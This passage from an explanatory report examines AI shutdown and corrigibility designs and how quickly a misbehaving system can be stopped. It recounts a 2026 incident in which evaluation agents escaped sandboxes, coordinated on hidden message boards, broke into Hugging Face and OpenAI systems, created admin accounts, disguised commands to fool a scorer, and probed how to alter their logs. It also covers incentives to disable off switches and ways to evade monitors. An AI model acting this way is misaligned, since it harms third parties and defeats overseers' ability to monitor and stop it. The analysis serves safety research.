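Another approach is to change how the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, outdoor work is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay inside. A robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do that instead.

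In their solution, the operator's command, such as an order to stand still, temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action during an interruption. The agent's learning method must also keep these forced actions from changing what it learns about the task.

Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped depends on its learning algorithm. An algorithm called Q-learning values an action by the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available next. A forced stop does not lower that estimate, because the best action is still available. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so it learns to give low values to places where people often stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen itself.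 They also prove a weaker result for an ideal agent that learns to act well in any predictable world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself.

The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume that the world has a finite number of situations and that the agent can get from any one to any other and keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions could prevent this exploration, so each press of the button works only with some probability, which rises towards 1 over time. Under one schedule the proofs allow, a press could still fail 7 percent of the time after a million steps. The designer can choose a lower failure rate, but the agent then explores more slowly in the situations where people interrupt it. An operator would therefore need another way to stop the agent in an emergency during training.

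Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their approach works for policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses methods of this kind.

An agent that has learned to ignore interruptions acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to repair a broken stop button or prepare for a shutdown it knows is coming. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. It should leave its work in a safe state beforehand, but they suggest that getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

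### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot aims to do what is best for a person but is not sure what that is. It can act without asking (which includes disabling the switch), propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

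Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore waits, because the person can tell whether the action is good.

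People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43 percent. The robot tolerates fewer errors as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Robot waits if the person errs less than | Otherwise it |
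|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | acts without asking |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts without asking |

When the robot is 99 percent confident that its action is good, a person who errs 5 percent of the time would reduce its expected payoff by about 0.5 by stopping good actions and raise it by only about 0.2 by stopping bad ones, so the robot disables the switch. The fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the robot's incentive to wait still shrinks as it becomes more certain.

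A system is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Ignoring the person is dangerous when the system is confident but wrong, which is when people most need the off switch.

Later papers examined how uncertain the robot should be about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. A more capable robot will probably learn more about what people want, and so lose some of the uncertainty that made it defer.

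*The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a condition in the original work: a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. For example, it might read its owner's messages to find out what she thinks of the plan.

A more basic objection is that the robot must already be trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry about an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. Such an agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist people who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them, because it has no uncertainty about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

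Unlike the first two designs, this one gives the robot a reason to repair its switch. The robot would give up points for a repair, up to the value of a working switch. With a perfect judge, that value is 6 points at 60 percent confidence but only 0.2 at 99 percent. The same reasoning could lead the robot to give its successors an off switch, although the game does not include successors.

### Comparing only runs of the same length

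Thornley's own design drops completeness, one of the conditions of his theorems. His agents have preferences only between runs of the same length, a property he calls POST (Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories). Such an agent prefers four facts to three in a short run, and five to four in a long run, but has no preference between a short run and a long one.

Suppose a research agent can leave its shutdown button alone or spend some of its time guarding it:

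| Plan | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 5 | 10% |
| Guard the button | 2 | 4 | 90% |

An ordinary agent weighs each outcome by its probability. It expects 3.2 facts if it leaves the button alone and 3.8 if it guards the button, so it guards the button. Thornley's agent compares the two plans separately for short runs and for long runs. Leaving the button alone yields more facts in both comparisons, so the agent chooses that plan regardless of how likely a long run is.

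To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues use a method called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent repeats the same task many times and can choose how long each run lasts. It is rewarded for how well it does given the length it chose, but the reward shrinks each time it chooses that length again. Suppose perfect work earns 1 point in a run of either length, and each repeat cuts the reward for that length by 10 percent. Ten long runs would earn about 6.5 points, while five long and five short would earn about 8.2. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing the length at random and then working as well as it can.

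Thorstad reports that in 2026 Cullen and colleagues achieved near-optimal results with this method in gridworlds, small simulated boards that an agent moves around. This shows that the method can produce the intended behaviour when the trainer knows the best possible score for each run length. Nobody knows that score for an agent repairing software or running a business, so the trainer would have to estimate it. If the estimates were too low for long runs, the agent could get more reward by staying on.

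*Corrigibility Transformation* makes two objections to the design. First, the agent can perform worse because it ignores how likely each run length is, so it may prepare carefully for a long run that will almost certainly not happen. Second, the agent could keep working after a shutdown command, because even if the command has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the agent plans as if it were guaranteed to fail.

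The rule restrains the agent only when tampering would set back its work. If it could block the button without any loss, it would have no reason not to. It also has no reason to make repairs that set back its work. If fixing a broken button takes an hour and means one fewer fact in runs of either length, the agent leaves it broken, based on the same comparison that stopped it from guarding the button. For the same reason, it would not spend time making its successors obedient unless its training rewarded that separately.

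### Systems that want to be switched off

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, rather than removing its preference about shutdown. The developer would make the shutdown button hard to reach and offer access to it in exchange for completed tasks. A system that could not reach the button without help would do the tasks to get access. If the system were more powerful than the developer expected, it would reach the button without help and switch itself off.

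Conitzer develops this into what he calls a safety valve. The system sits inside two nested sandboxes with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any ability that would worry the developers can break out and reach the button. For instance, the developers could set up a public website and shut the system down as soon as it visits. A system that gained free access to the web could then achieve its goal of being shut down with a single visit, and would have no need to do anything else there.

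The system must still communicate with people, and it might learn to manipulate them before it can break out. Conitzer proposes adding another exit, such as puzzles about how people think that are easier than manipulating an operator. A manipulative system might also persuade somebody to visit the website. This approach works only if the developers foresee every dangerous ability and make an exit for each.

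Conitzer warns that a system whose goal is to be shut down could create other powerful AI systems to make sure that its shutdown succeeds, and these would still be running afterwards. It might also delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to make success more certain. Developers could tell it to shut down quickly and without side effects, but they would have to define side effects precisely.

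The system's goal also has to be chosen carefully. A system that aims only to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources so that it can keep pressing it to be sure. One that aims only to be off might choose a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the system aims to shut itself down by pressing the button.

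He also sketches a proof that developers using a safety valve would never create a dangerous system. It depends on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- The developers test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

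The last assumption is about people, and there is reason to doubt it. When OpenAI's agents found ways out of their sandboxes in autumn 2026, the company fixed the flaws and resumed training. That makes sense for an ordinary sandbox, but patching a safety valve in the same way would make the button harder to reach and let developers continue to more dangerous systems. Customers could also depend on a system for years before it worked out how to switch itself off. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system will solve either at once or never.

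The other designs require that a system not try to get its shutdown button pressed, so a shutdown-seeking system fails by their standards. Thorstad drops this requirement from his definition of the problem. He does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Safety valves rely on the agent doing this, but they also give it a reason to look dangerous if that is the quickest way to get people to switch it off.

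### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines several of these aims in one design. Current training methods usually merge everything a developer wants into a single score, so a large enough reward for the task can outweigh obedience. Nayebi keeps five scores separate and gives them decreasing weights:

1. waiting for a person's approval;
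2. preserving the off switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding side effects and irreversible actions;
5. doing the task.

The weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower-priority scores can never make up for a loss on the top one. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval earns 7 points and acting without it loses 7, a difference of 14. Even if acting without approval improved the truthfulness, side-effect and task scores by the largest possible amounts, the agent would gain only 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points, so it waits.

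Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the agent's best strategy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch as it is, tell the truth and avoid side effects. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent waits however confident it is and however poor the person's judgement. But an agent that handles thousands of invoices would need thousands of approvals, and the person giving them would probably soon stop reading the requests. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. His proof that such an agent benefits people assumes that the person switches it off whenever its action would be worse than stopping.

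The switch score is also flawed because it penalises increases as well as decreases in the chance that the switch works. The agent will not break a working switch, but it loses points for repairing a broken one, even though Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to make such repairs.

A second theorem covers longer tasks and allows for errors in how the agent has learned its scores. It requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed a bound that depends on the total of all the weights and on the agent's patience. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, while the total is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if the agent values the next step's reward at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Such an agent would be too impatient for most useful work.

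The guarantee also weakens quickly as the task gets longer. If the agent values each step at a tenth of the one before, every additional step makes the theorem's limit on the chance of failure about ten times looser. Over ten steps, the learning errors would have to be below about one part in a billion for the limit to be informative. The proof therefore gives almost no assurance that such an agent would behave well on a long task, though it doesn't show that the agent would misbehave.

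Nayebi handles successors by assuming that every agent the first one creates inherits the same five scores, and he acknowledges that an attacker could overwrite them. He then proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. An inspector can efficiently check a fixed number of steps ahead, but learns nothing about what the agent will do after that.

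### How the designs compare

| Design | Leaves the button alone? | Keeps it working? | Builds obedient successors? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Not always: it may press the button after bad luck | No | No | Proofs for a three-step model |
| Safe interruptibility | Yes, with some learning algorithms | No reason to | Not covered | Proofs for simple learning agents |
| Off-switch game | Only while unsure and facing a good judge | Yes, if the repair is cheap enough | Not covered | Proofs for a single decision |
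| Same-length comparison | Yes, if tampering has a cost | Not if repair has a cost | Not without extra training | Theory and gridworld experiments |
| Wanting shutdown | No, it tries to press it | Yes, for its own use | No, and it may build helpers that stay on | Informal argument |
| Ranked scores | Yes | Will not break it, but will not repair it | By assumption | Proofs under strict conditions |

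The designs do best at the narrowest task, which is keeping an agent from interfering with its own shutdown button. An agent that is indifferent to the button won't try to control whether it is pressed, but it also has no reason to put effort into maintaining it. The off-switch game avoids this problem by making the button valuable to the agent, but the agent's good behaviour then depends on what it believes about people. For a kill switch, it matters at least as much that the agent keeps the button working and doesn't build software that ignores it, since such software could leave people without control even if the agent never touches its own button.

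People can fill some of the gaps more easily than the agent can. Engineers can inspect and repair the switch themselves, as they do with emergency stops in factories, and they can deny an agent permission to start other agents. Both become harder as agents write more of the software that people would have to inspect.

### Applying the designs to language models

These designs are hard to apply to a language model because nobody writes its goals down as a formula. Utility indifference requires balancing the score an agent expects if the shutdown button is pressed against the score it expects if it isn't, and a chatbot's developer has no such numbers. The off-switch game requires a robot that tracks its uncertainty about what people want, but a language model may say it is unsure without that doubt affecting what it does.

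Nayebi suggests ways to approximate his five scores in a language model. Developers could measure deference by the probability that the model assigns to stopping, truthfulness by checking its statements against retrieved documents, and side effects by how much an action changes the model's internal representations. He does not report testing the whole design. He says the measures of truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

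Training may make a special design unnecessary. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding a system for deferring to people, and penalising it for avoiding shutdown, could make corrigibility stable. The paper calls this the strongest available reply to its own argument that agents will tend to resist human control. Biyani and colleagues found low failure rates in several models, which gives this view some support. The approach still depends on the training carrying over to unfamiliar situations.

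*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study based on a review of roughly 130 sources, concludes that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have not found a robust solution. Lee and colleagues point out that part of the difficulty is measurement, because the theoretical work on corrigibility provides no way to check whether a particular language model has it. Their benchmark and ShutdownMod both measure whether an agent halts, which is only part of what Soares and colleagues asked for.

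Researchers could test the rest with ordinary programming tasks. They could give a coding agent a project in which the stop script is broken and record whether it repairs the script, reports the fault or ignores it. They could then make the repair take longer and see when the agent gives up. To test successors, they could ask the agent to write a background helper program, without mentioning shutdown in the request, and check whether the helper obeys a stop command. The results may be poor, since the models in Song's experiments sometimes disabled another model's shutdown mechanism.

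## Whether a shutdown would come in time

An AI system that obeys every order to stop can still do lasting damage before anyone gives the order. The delay has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, tracing it to a particular system, deciding to stop that system, and carrying out the decision. A shutdown comes in time only if

noticing + tracing + deciding + carrying out < time until the harm becomes irreversible

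OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for halting research jobs covers only the halt itself, not earlier steps such as tracing the cause of the problem. People can shorten the delay by stopping everything at the first sign of trouble and tracing the cause afterwards, but this also stops systems that were working properly.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The cause was an ordinary software error, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission described in an order the following year. Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the same instructions triggered an old function that kept sending orders without detecting that the market had already filled them. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more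 than 4 million trades.

From about 8 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm had also set a limit for the account in which the unwanted shares accumulated, but no program enforced it. After the market opened, engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

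Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a stop after ten minutes would have avoided roughly three-quarters of the losses. Staff could have disconnected the trading system from the market without diagnosing the fault, but this would have halted legitimate orders too, and Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. They spent the time tracing the fault, which they could have done after disconnecting the system.

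### Two months of signs at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face unfolded more slowly than Knight's losses, and OpenAI had far more warning than Knight did. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident.

On May 12, an OpenAI agent in a training run left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but others found the note and began leaving their own, which turned the store into a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not understand the message board's significance.

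On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats this as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Staff had noticed and traced the activity two weeks before the attack, then decided not to stop the run.

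A week later, OpenAI did intervene. The agents' traffic knocked the software store offline on July 4, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had identified. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and shortly after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again by another route.

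The July 5 intervention came early enough, almost six days before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it failed because it did not last. The responders had treated the incident as a security flaw in one program, so once they fixed the flaw, they had no reason to keep the evaluations off. If they had known that agents were pooling their discoveries, they might have asked whether the same models would look for another way out.

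### The attack and Hugging Face's response

Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR, analyses what followed. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

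Many of the agents already had the answers to their tasks, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates them. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, according to its technical report, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. The attack also had no natural end, because the agents were looking for details of a check that did not exist.

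The following times are in UTC, counted from the moment a Hugging Face server first gave up its secrets.

| Time elapsed | Date and time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns its secret settings to an agent |
| 26 minutes | July 11, 05:04 | Working Hugging Face credentials appear on the message board |
| 11.5 hours | July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
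| 21 hours | July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once |
| 44 hours | July 13, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 58 hours | July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 199 hours | July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 205 hours | July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |

The biggest drop in activity came at about 01:30 on July 12, and nobody has publicly explained it. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the agents, because so many stopped together, including all of the most important coordinators. They found no sign that the agents expected to run out of computing budget at that point. This unexplained shutdown slowed the attack more than any deliberate one had by then.

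Hugging Face removed the remaining agents on July 13 by cutting their access to its network. Its defences had raised alarms during the attack, but no one connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report. The attack also fell on a weekend. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that a serious alert would now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

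The volume of activity made the attack harder to follow. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds. At a minute per action, a person would need 128 hours to review them. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack, which it says took hours instead of days. But the tracing took longer than it would have otherwise because the first models it tried refused to analyse the attackers' commands. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers.

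### Nine days to the stop

Hugging Face could lock the agents out but could not turn them off, and when it disclosed the attack, it did not know whose they were. OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity there started the investigation that led to the stop. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found in the agents' files. It learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because somebody had used them in the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

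The first step towards stopping the runs came 205 hours after the first leak. Noticing the problem took 199 of those hours, or 97 percent. Tracing the alert to ExploitGym and deciding to act took about five and a half more. OpenAI did not finish blocking new ExploitGym runs until some time on July 20. A faster shutdown mechanism would have shortened that last stage, but most of the delay would have remained.

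The agents made further progress in the hours after the alert. At 14:43, they read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, and by 16:48 they had created a new administrator account. At 17:34, one of them solved its test problem, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

Responders had more to do after stopping the runs. In the first hours of July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 places where the agents had exchanged messages. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. Six days later, they found another version still in use and shut that down too. Finding every copy on its own computers took OpenAI ten days from the first stop.

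Anthropic's test breaches took longer to come to light. The company disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest of which dated from April, according to the Anadolu Agency. It began looking for breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure. A kill switch can't help an operator stop a breach that it doesn't discover for three months, even if the switch works in seconds.

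OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI systems read agents' written reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, responders would then have paused the run by about 05:10 on July 10, more than four hours before an agent shared the Hugging Face logins that the attack relied on. The pause might still have come too late for one customer of the cloud company Modal, because the agents had taken over that customer's application on the morning of July 9.

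This claim is based on a replay of an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. A monitor may take longer to recognise behaviour that nobody has seen before. The claim is still plausible because the agents openly described their actions in their written reasoning. One wrote that the group was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

With these changes, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide. The stop itself takes 35 seconds, so the total delay is up to about an hour, nearly all of it spent notifying staff and waiting for their decision. That is much shorter than nine days but longer than the 26 minutes the agents needed to share Hugging Face's credentials, so the monitor has to flag the agents before the break-in for a shutdown to prevent it.

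### The argument that a stop will come too late

Some people doubt that better monitoring can solve the problem, because they expect the first emergency that really requires a kill switch to be one that the switch cannot handle. Their argument has four premises:

1. A system may gain dangerous abilities together with the ability to defeat its switch.
2. It may hide those abilities until it can use them.
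3. People will hesitate to stop a system they depend on.
4. Some harm cannot be undone.

The fourth premise sets a deadline, and each of the other three gives a reason to expect people to miss it. The argument can therefore hold even if one or two of those are wrong, but it fails if people can undo the harm, however long they take to respond.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say the underlying question is whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act "while effective intervention remains possible". They compare what AI systems can do over time with how well people can monitor and interrupt them. If AI capabilities grow faster, the gap widens. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have had room to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

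#### Danger and evasion arriving together

The first premise is well founded for hacking. To disable a monitor or block a stop command, agents would need much the same skills that let them break into Hugging Face. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no attempt to use them to blind the tool, and its staff stopped the runs that evening.

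Abilities can also jump from one model to the next, as they did between two versions of Claude in Palisade's self-copying experiment. A company that had judged its kill switch adequate for the earlier version might have found it inadequate for the later one.

The premise is weaker for other dangers. A model that gives expert advice on making a pathogen may not be good at hacking, and its developer could withdraw it as easily as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Even a skilled system could defeat a switch only if it knew the switch existed, reached it before anyone used it, and had some reason to interfere.

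#### Hidden abilities

The evidence on whether agents can hide their actions is mixed. Agents in the July incident extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found places where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These trials were small and obvious. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless the two were looking at different records. An investigator who relies on falsified transcripts could take longer to find the cause of a problem, or could identify the wrong cause.

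According to both accounts, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. They made little effort to escape human notice. Their traffic crashed a server, and they described their plans in plain words. But an agent that was trying to avoid human notice could use the same techniques more carefully. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

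#### Hesitation

People do hesitate to stop a system because of what they would lose, but the June 27 decision seems to have come more from a failure to see the danger than from reluctance. The staff correctly explained the alert as agents in a hacking test behaving like hackers, which made the activity seem normal. The engineers at Knight were busy trying to repair their system, not reluctant to stop it.

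Rules written in advance can correct both mistakes by listing the signs that require a stop, even when somebody has a plausible explanation for them. OpenAI is now writing such rules, and one trigger is agents coordinating across separate runs without permission, which staff had seen in May. This premise describes how organisations have behaved so far, and it is the easiest one for them to change.

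#### Harm that nobody can undo

Most of the damage at Hugging Face was reversible. The company replaced its credentials, rebuilt its servers, and found no unauthorised changes to the software it publishes and no harm to its customers' models. But the agents began copying private code and datasets on the first morning, and that copying cannot be undone. The most sensitive material they are known to have reached was the answers to two hacking tests. Knight never got its money back, but investors rescued the firm within days.

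Neither case involved the kind of harm that the argument depends on, such as deaths, a released pathogen or a model that has spread to computers no one can find. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a serious disaster that people recover from and a permanent one, and insist that each step between them needs its own evidence. The July incident showed that a developer could take nine days to stop its agents. It provides little evidence about whether such agents could have done something irreversible in that time.

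To prevent some harms, a shutdown would have to happen very quickly. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems, patients could die within minutes. A shutdown that required waking somebody up would be too slow, so the hospital would have to rely on limiting what the agent could do in the first place.

### Early incidents as a warning

One reply to the argument is that AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, and that people will learn from the small failures. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". In response, the company paused some training, extended its monitoring and rewrote its emergency procedures, and Anthropic looked for breaches of its own. The damage was still limited when the companies took these steps, which is consistent with the reply.

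But a warning shortens the next delay only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The events of May and June were warnings too, and they had little effect. Those who saw the message board were not the ones who later had to judge how serious it was.

A missed warning can also make the next incident more likely. The model that drove the July attack was trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Its training began on June 11, according to Willison. In some of the training tasks, models earned rewards after breaking the limits of their environment, and the rate of such probing increased over one run. If OpenAI had closed the message board and the route in late May, when staff first noticed them, it would have removed a likely cause of the attack before the training began.

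### Triggers that need no decision

Another reply is to let software decide. OpenAI says its long-term aim is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. As a first step, it is building a mechanism that ends an evaluation if paged staff do not respond within a short time. An automatic trigger removes almost all of the time spent deciding. Knight could have had such a trigger if it had connected its account limit to the program that sent orders.

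Automatic triggers are difficult because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs a million agents a month, and ten of them behave dangerously. A monitor that catches 90 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand would raise nine correct alarms and about a thousand false ones. If each alarm stopped only the agent concerned, the company would lose about a thousand runs out of a million, which it could easily tolerate. If each alarm shut down the whole model, the service would stop more than 30 times a day.

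A narrow stop can therefore trigger automatically on weak evidence, while a broad one needs stronger evidence. Suppose the company adds a second monitor that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Only about one harmless run in a million would set off both. If the company required both to agree, it would get about eight correct alarms and one false one a month. It would miss 19 percent of the dangerous runs instead of 10 percent, but its narrow triggers would still catch many of those. Hugging Face's experience fits this arithmetic, since several of its tools had raised alarms but it had no way to combine them.

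Two monitors are rarely independent. If both are AI models that read an agent's written reasoning, an agent that writes nothing incriminating will get past both. One monitor could read the reasoning while another watched network traffic, which an agent must produce to attack another company.

Attackers can also exploit an automatic trigger. Someone who learns what sets it off can stop a business at will, and an agent with the same knowledge can stay just below the threshold. An agent with the monitor's credentials might disable the monitor. The trigger should therefore also fire when the monitor stops reporting, as a dead man's switch does, even though ordinary faults will then stop some agents.

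A trigger can only react to signs that somebody has thought of. Before May 2026, few people would have written a rule about agents leaving notes for one another in the folder names of a software store. A rule against any unapproved internet access would have been easier to think of, and it would have fired on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack.

### Moving the stop before release

Companies can also avoid having to shut a model down in a hurry by testing it before release and not releasing it if it fails. At that stage nobody depends on the model, no customer is running it as an agent, and the developer controls every copy. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in this way.

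The Hugging Face attack weakens this reply because it took place during such tests. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, so that it could measure the full extent of its models' abilities. In a later experiment, it found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. The models were therefore most dangerous during testing, the stage that was supposed to come before any danger. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems in tests before release.

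Testing can give a model its first chance to act on anything outside the laboratory, so the monitoring and the stop command have to be working before the first test begins. In July, OpenAI's monitors that read agents' reasoning covered most of its internal coding work and many training runs, but not these evaluations.

### How close July came to loss of control

Five months before the incident, the International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. The July agents acted outside anyone's control for days. But "loss of control" implies that control is hard to regain, and OpenAI stopped the runs within hours once it understood what was happening.

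Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more alarmed. Writing on her own behalf shortly after the investigation, she compared the attack with the cheating researchers had seen in models six months earlier, which typically involved one agent editing a test or looking up an answer. By comparison, she felt that July was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had in mind the number of agents, their cooperation, the length of their projects and their attempts to falsify records. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. They could then draw later, more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She was unsure whether people would get another warning as clear as this one.

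Two other commentators, neither replying to Cotra, saw less that was new in the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* said the novelty was the attacker's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes", and recommended familiar remedies such as short-lived credentials and better isolation. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, wrote that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", and distinguished what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed them to do.

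The sceptics are right that ordinary mistakes made the attack possible. One stolen credential opened several of Hugging Face's clusters because it had been given far too much access. But even if only the attack's speed and autonomy were new, as the sceptics say, those are the qualities that make it harder to shut down an attack in time. A human team using the same methods would have needed sleep, and would probably have taken longer than the 13 hours this attack took to get from one server to control of several clusters.

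Cotra's "50%" is harder to assess because there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The agents were also trying to get a passing score, a much narrower aim than that of the agents she fears, and several refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. She also forecast that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation of this kind within six months. That forecast is more specific and can be checked from the end of February 2027.

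## Who may order a shutdown

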